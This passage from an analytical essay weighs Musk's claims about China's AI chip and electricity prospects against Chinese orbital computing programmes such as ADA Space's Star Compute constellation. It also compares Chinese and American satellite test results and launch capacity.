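Musk told CCTV that China would solve its compute problem faster than most people expected, and that better lithography and chipmaking would end its chip shortage in roughly two to three years. That would be between September 2028 and September 2029, about when he expects Starmind to reach very large volume.

If filling the gap means matching Nvidia, Huawei would need extraordinary growth to meet the forecast. Nvidia makes 26 times as much compute as Huawei. If Nvidia's output keeps growing 2.5-fold each year, Huawei would have to increase its own more than sevenfold each year to catch up in three years, or nearly 13-fold each year to catch up in two. By comparison, Huawei will make nearly twice as many chips in 2026 as in 2025.

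Epoch AI also expects China's own advanced lithography machines to arrive only after 2030. In the meantime, Huawei plans to improve its chips mainly by putting more silicon into each one and, from 2030, by stacking layers of circuits. Nvidia plans to stack layers of much denser circuits in 2028. Epoch AI concludes that Huawei's chips will stay three to four years behind until at least 2030, even if the company meets its targets.

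Musk's own estimate for new chip factories also weakens his argument. He says TSMC and Samsung take five years to bring a new factory to high volume. At that pace, a Chinese factory started today would not reach high volume until 2031, even if China already had the machines. Musk may think China can build faster, as he hopes to do with Terafab, and existing factories could install new machines sooner. But China would first have to make the machines work reliably, which took Western suppliers many years.

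The forecast is more plausible if Musk meant only that China would have enough compute for its companies to compete. Chinese labs already make models nearly as good as the best with a small share of the world's chips, and a few large shipments of H200s would help them greatly. But Musk gains from exaggerating China's progress, because a stronger rival makes orbital computing seem more urgent.

Musk's argument has better support for a date several years later than his. One of the forecasters behind AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, wrote in a comment on the discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* that China has "a very serious chance" of overtaking the United States after 2030. By then, the forecaster argued, China might have mastered the most advanced lithography, and power shortages would be slowing the United States more than they do now.

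### When electricity would decide

Electricity would decide the contest only if China could make or buy tens of millions of H100-equivalents a year and American companies had more chips than they could power. China looks unlikely to get that many chips before the 2030s unless Washington lets it buy them freely. American companies may come close to having more chips than they can power in 2027 if Musk's chip forecast is right, but most of the evidence suggests that chips will remain the tighter limit in both countries until at least 2028.

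China's chips would also have to avoid falling too far behind America's in efficiency. At this year's rates, China adds about 3.4 times as much electricity as the United States, so its new electricity could power more computing if its chips needed less than 3.4 times as much power for the same work. The gap is already close to that limit, according to Horinger's figures. If it were wider, China would have to use more of its spare capacity and build power plants faster.

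All of these conditions could hold at once in the 2030s. China would then have both the chips and the electricity, and the United States would need a large new source of power to stay ahead in compute. Orbit could provide that power if SpaceX had lowered the cost of computing there and China had not also moved computing into orbit.

### Other ways to compete

If the contest is over wealth, anything that slows China down or speeds up the United States is a way to compete.

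Export controls slow China down. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s sold to China in 2026 would give it more AI compute than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Those chips would do as much computing as about 12,000 Starmind satellites carrying GB300 racks. Washington could keep that much compute out of China by refusing the export licences, though Nvidia would lose the sales. But controls don't make Americans richer, and they give China a reason to develop its own chips sooner. Musk's view that controls alone won't be enough is reasonable for the 2030s, but for the next few years they are probably the most powerful tool the United States has.

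American data centres in allied countries add compute without using the American grid, and the November rule gives the US government some control over whether those centres can serve Chinese customers.

The most direct alternative to putting computing in orbit is building more power supplies in the US. One gigawatt of GB300 racks, on the ground or in orbit, has about twice the computing power of all the chips Huawei will make in 2026. Musk expects SpaceX to add roughly 13 GW on the ground by the end of 2027, before Starmind adds anything substantial. That could provide more than 20 times the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output.

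## China's own plans for computing in orbit

Musk told Baron that space would put the United States ahead as long as China could not match it there. China has already started putting AI computing in orbit, and by November 2026 it had more there than the United States, according to published figures. But its satellites are small, and it launches far less weight each year than SpaceX does.

### Two uses for a computer in orbit

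Most of the Chinese projects, unlike Starmind, are meant to process satellite images in orbit. Satellites that photograph the Earth collect more data than they can send down, because each one passes over a ground station for only a few minutes at a time. Li Chao, an engineer at the state-backed research institute Zhejiang Lab, says users can make effective use of less than 10% of the data, according to China Daily's *Space-AI computing solutions paving way for faster smart tech development* (2026). A computer in orbit can examine the pictures and send down only the result, such as the position of a fire.

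This kind of computing can be worth having even if it costs much more than doing the same work on Earth, because computers on the ground would get the pictures hours later or not at all. It also needs far fewer satellites. Li said that each added satellite helps less once a network covers the Earth well enough.

An orbital data centre does work that a computer on the ground could do just as well, so it has to compete on cost or access to power. 凤凰网 concluded in November that Chinese companies already earn money from processing images in orbit, that selling computing to other satellites has only just begun, and that data centres in space are still a long way off. Ling (2026) draws the same contrast between China's aims and SpaceX's in *China targets new space-based computing network to process data born in orbit*.

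### The main Chinese programmes

| Programme | Who runs it | In orbit | Plan | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-Body | Zhejiang Lab | 12 | About 100 satellites by 2027, 1,000 by 2032 | Satellite data |
| Star Compute | ADA Space | 20, including the same 12 | 100 before 2028, 1,000 by 2030, 2,800 by 2035 | Satellite data and general AI |
| Tiansuan | Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications | 8 | 300 | Satellite data and experiments |
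| Xingshu | Fudan University and a Shanghai company | None reported | About 1,000 | Satellite data, with computing for rent by the hour |
| Beijing space data centre | A city-backed group of 54 organisations | 1 | Small-scale use after a second test satellite | General AI |

ADA Space (国星宇航), a private company in Chengdu, launched the first 12 satellites with Zhejiang Lab in May 2025, and both count them as their own. ADA Space launched eight more on 14 October 2026 and finished building another five in November. Its full network would have 2,400 satellites for answering queries and 400 for training. Xinhua's *Across China* (2026) describes space computing as a complement to computing on the ground and says the company plans to link its network to more than 100 data centres on Earth.

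The full network would be small compared with Musk's plans. It would have around a million petaflops for training and several hundred thousand for answering queries, according to *Proyecto chino “Cómputo Estelar” completa pruebas de entrenamiento de modelos de IA* (Deng and Li, 2026). A petaflop is a million billion calculations a second, and Nvidia's H100 chip does about two petaflops at 8-bit precision. If ADA Space's figures use the same precision, the network would equal roughly 650,000 H100s. A GB300 rack does about 360 petaflops at that precision, so about 3,600 of SpaceX's AI1 satellites could do the same work. They would use a little over 40% of the gigawatt that SpaceX hoped to have in orbit by the end of 2027, while ADA Space's target for its full network is 2035.

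The Beijing project is closer to Musk's idea. The city announced it in November 2025 with the aim of building a data centre of more than a gigawatt in dawn-dusk orbit. A city official said this November that Beijing had included space data centres in its plans for 2026 to 2030, 新京报 reported. Orbital Chenguang (轨道辰光), the company formed to commercialise the project, has raised money from Lenovo, Baidu's venture arm and Beijing's AI fund. It also has 57.7 billion yuan ($8.4 billion) in credit agreements and letters of intent from banks, according to 金融界. The company may never be able to borrow that much, since the total includes letters of intent as well as agreed credit.

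In January 2026 China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), the main state space contractor, said it would build "gigawatt-class" computing infrastructure in space within five years, Reuters reported.

### What the satellites have done

The best evidence so far comes from the eight satellites that ADA Space launched in October. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, tested them in orbit. ADA Space summarised the results for its shareholders on 25 November, as reported in 智通财经's *国星宇航(06935)公布星算计划02组AI智算星座的第三方在轨测试情况* (2026).

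Many reports said that CAICT had found nearly 50 POPS in this group, but that figure is ADA Space's own total for all 20 of its computing satellites and is not among the results CAICT confirmed. A POPS is a million billion operations a second, the same as a petaflop except that it can also count whole-number arithmetic. Libra, the most powerful satellite, has a nominal 32 petaflops, and the first 12 satellites have about 5 petaflops in total.

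CAICT confirmed that a satellite had trained and run Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba language model with 32 billion parameters. It also confirmed a continuous training run of 45 minutes and 33 seconds that updated all of a model's parameters and steadily reduced its errors. ADA Space listed these as separate results and did not say that the long run used Qwen3-32B.

Even if it did, the satellite could have made only small adjustments to a finished model. Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token of text. At its full 32 petaflops, Libra could process at most 450 million tokens in that time. Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, so repeating that training for the 32-billion-parameter version would take Libra about 80,000 runs of the same length.

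The run still lasted three times as long as the roughly 15 minutes Google's test satellite can manage. The table compares the main test satellites with AI1.

| Satellite | Launch | Power | Nominal computing | Longest reported run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starcloud's (US) | November 2025 | Up to 0.7 kW for its chip | 2 POPS (8-bit) | Not reported |
| Chenguang-1 (Beijing) | July 2026 | 6 kW at peak | 25 POPS (4-bit) | Not reported |
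| Google's (US) | October 2026 | Not reported | About 7 POPS (8-bit) | About 15 minutes |
| Libra (ADA Space) | October 2026 | Cooling for about 10 kW | 32 POPS (8-bit) | 45 minutes 33 seconds |
| AI1 (SpaceX) | Planned for 2027 | 120 kW on average | One Nvidia rack | – |

Chips can do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so Chenguang-1's 4-bit figure makes it look more powerful than an 8-bit figure would.

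CAICT also found that Libra's liquid cooling and fold-out radiators worked normally and could support a 10-kilowatt computer running continuously. This finding matters more for judging Starmind than the training record does. But the 45-minute run lasted less than half an orbit, and AI1 would have to shed 12 times as much heat all day. CAICT judged the approach "initially feasible", which is more modest than the headline of the company press release that reported it, ACN Newswire's *CAICT Tests Confirm Adaspace's In-Orbit Training World Record* (2026).

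Chenguang-1 weighs about 400 kilograms and has a peak power of 15 kilowatts per tonne, compared with the 70 that SpaceX lists for its AI1 design. Its graphene radiator sheds 500 watts per square metre, about a third of Musk's target. Small satellites usually get less power per tonne, because parts such as the control computer weigh about the same whatever the size of the satellite. But at Chenguang-1's ratio, China would have to launch about 67,000 tonnes to build a gigawatt, nearly five times as much as SpaceX would with AI1.

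All of this is tiny compared with the computing on the ground. Beijing alone had 82,000 petaflops of AI computing capacity in mid-2026, up 22,000 in six months, 北京日报 reported. That increase was more than 400 times the capacity of ADA Space's whole network.

### Orders, losses and doubts about cost

ADA Space listed its shares in Hong Kong on 13 November, a week after Musk spoke to Baron. It priced the shares at the bottom of its range, raising HK$750 million (about $96 million), and they slipped on the first day, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI satellite maker Adaspace slips in Hong Kong debut* (2026). SpaceX had raised nearly 800 times as much in June.

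Securities Daily (证券日报) reported that the company had orders for 114 satellites worth 3.475 billion yuan by 20 October. That is about 30 million yuan, or $4.4 million, per satellite. It signed 77 of the orders within five months. It plans to build 16 satellites in the rest of 2026, 36 in 2027 and 60 in 2028. With the 20 already in orbit, it would have at most 72 by the end of 2027, short of its target of 100 before 2028.

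Its customers are mostly local governments and state companies, and five of them provided 91% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. It lost 151 million yuan in those six months on revenue of 226 million. 凤凰网 calculated that it waits an average of 611 days for payment and keeps only 7% of its satellite customers. Many of its investors are also local governments, which want factories in their own cities. State backing can keep such a company going for years without profits, but its orders are weak evidence of demand for computing in orbit, because the customers are buying satellites.

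There is some demand abroad for Chinese computing satellites. STAR.VISION, another Chinese company, sold Oman a network of 20, which ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Space Ventures Accelerate Global Expansion with Record Satellite Export* (2026) calls China's largest commercial satellite export.

Chinese investors have also heard warnings about cost. Shunho's January estimate of five to ten years, or 2031 to 2036, is close to the dates that Google's engineers and Bain give. It listed radiation, difficult maintenance, debris and unsettled rules on data and space traffic as obstacles. Listed companies have legal reasons to be cautious, but Shunho has owned more than 20% of Orbital Chenguang and gains if investors are enthusiastic, so its warning deserves some weight. 凤凰网 adds that nobody knows what it will cost to replace satellites that can't be repaired, and that radiation-resistant chips are a generation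 behind those in data centres.

### The launch gap

China made 92 orbital launches in 2025 and put 377 spacecraft into orbit. SpaceX's Falcon 9 alone flew more than 160 times. The difference in payload weight is larger, because most Falcon 9 flights carry a full load of Starlink satellites and many Chinese rockets are smaller. By a rough estimate, SpaceX launched 2,000 tonnes. If the Chinese rockets carried an average of 5 tonnes each, which is probably generous, China launched 460 tonnes, less than a quarter as much.

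If China had used all 460 tonnes for satellites as light as AI1, it would have put 32 megawatts of computing into orbit. At that rate, a gigawatt would have taken about 30 years. CASC's five-year plan therefore depends on rockets that China doesn't yet fly regularly. SpaceX would have launched only 140 megawatts with its 2,000 tonnes, so Musk's plan also needs a new rocket.

Computing satellites also have to share China's limited launch capacity with internet satellites. China plans two internet networks like Starlink, with about 28,000 satellites between them, and had launched only 244 by December 2025. Liu Jian, a vice-president of the rocket company LandSpace, has estimated that China will need 3,000 launches over ten years, each carrying 20 satellites. That is 300 launches a year, more than three times the 2025 rate.

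Reusable rockets are the obvious way to close the gap, and China has made quick progress with them. In December 2025, LandSpace's Zhuque-3 and the state-built Long March 12A both reached orbit on their first flights, but neither booster landed safely. LandSpace had recovered a Zhuque-3 by the end of August 2026, according to a headline from the Hong Kong China News Agency (香港中通社).

SpaceX first landed a Falcon 9 booster in 2015 and needed ten years to reach 160 flights a year. At the same pace, China would reach that rate in about 2036. It could be faster, because its engineers can copy what worked and several companies are trying at once. But the rocket that launched ADA Space's satellites in October was an older LandSpace model that can't be reused. A Falcon 9 takes off every two or three days, while the LandSpace rocket flew 29 days after the previous one, which the company presented as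 a sign of progress (Deng, 2026, *China launches eight new satellites to advance space-based AI computing network*).

Money is another limit. Chinese commercial space companies raised 12.8 billion yuan (about $1.9 billion) in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier, but LandSpace alone has lost almost 3.8 billion yuan over three years.

Recovering boosters would only bring China level with the Falcon 9. Musk told CCTV that the Falcon 9 still discards its upper stage on every flight, which he compared to scrapping a medium-sized airliner. Starship is supposed to reuse its upper stage as well. China's closest equivalent is the Long March 9, a state-built heavy rocket. Plans its designers presented in 2023 and 2024 had it first flying around 2033 and becoming fully reusable later. Private Chinese companies may build a fully reusable rocket sooner, but none has flown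 one yet, and neither has SpaceX.

### How long an American lead would last

If SpaceX starts reusing both stages of Starship in 2027 or 2028, and China follows between 2033 and 2040, the United States would lead by roughly five to thirteen years in cheap heavy launches. The lower half of that range seems more likely, because the Chinese dates come from an old plan and China has beaten several of its deadlines in space.

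A five-year lead could be decisive if Musk reaches his targets. At 200 GW a year, SpaceX would have a terawatt in orbit before China could launch anything comparable. The United States would have far more computing than China, and if superintelligence arrived in those years, as Musk expects, China might never catch up. SpaceX would also have filled many of the most useful orbits.

The argument that computing in orbit would give the US a decisive lead depends on how often Starship flies. If Starship flew as often as the Falcon 9 did in 2025, it could launch less than 6 GW of computing in five years. That is less than half of what SpaceX expects to add on the ground in 2027 alone. At that rate, even a years-long American monopoly on computing in orbit would not change the competition with China much.

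Musk told CCTV that China could master full rocket reuse, which suggests that the monopoly would end. SpaceX would also have to replace its satellites about every five years to keep its lead, while a late starter could fill its first fleet with newer chips. China is already reserving room for such a fleet. In December 2025 it applied to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates satellite frequencies, for 203,000 satellites in low orbit. At its 2025 launch rate, China would need more than 500 years to launch them all, so the application is more a claim on frequencies and orbits than a launch schedule.

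China also has less need to put computing in orbit, because chips limit its AI more than electricity does. A Chinese company that gets a good AI chip can run it on the ground right away, for much less than launching it would cost. So even if China stays years behind in orbit, it could catch up in total computing by making or buying more chips.
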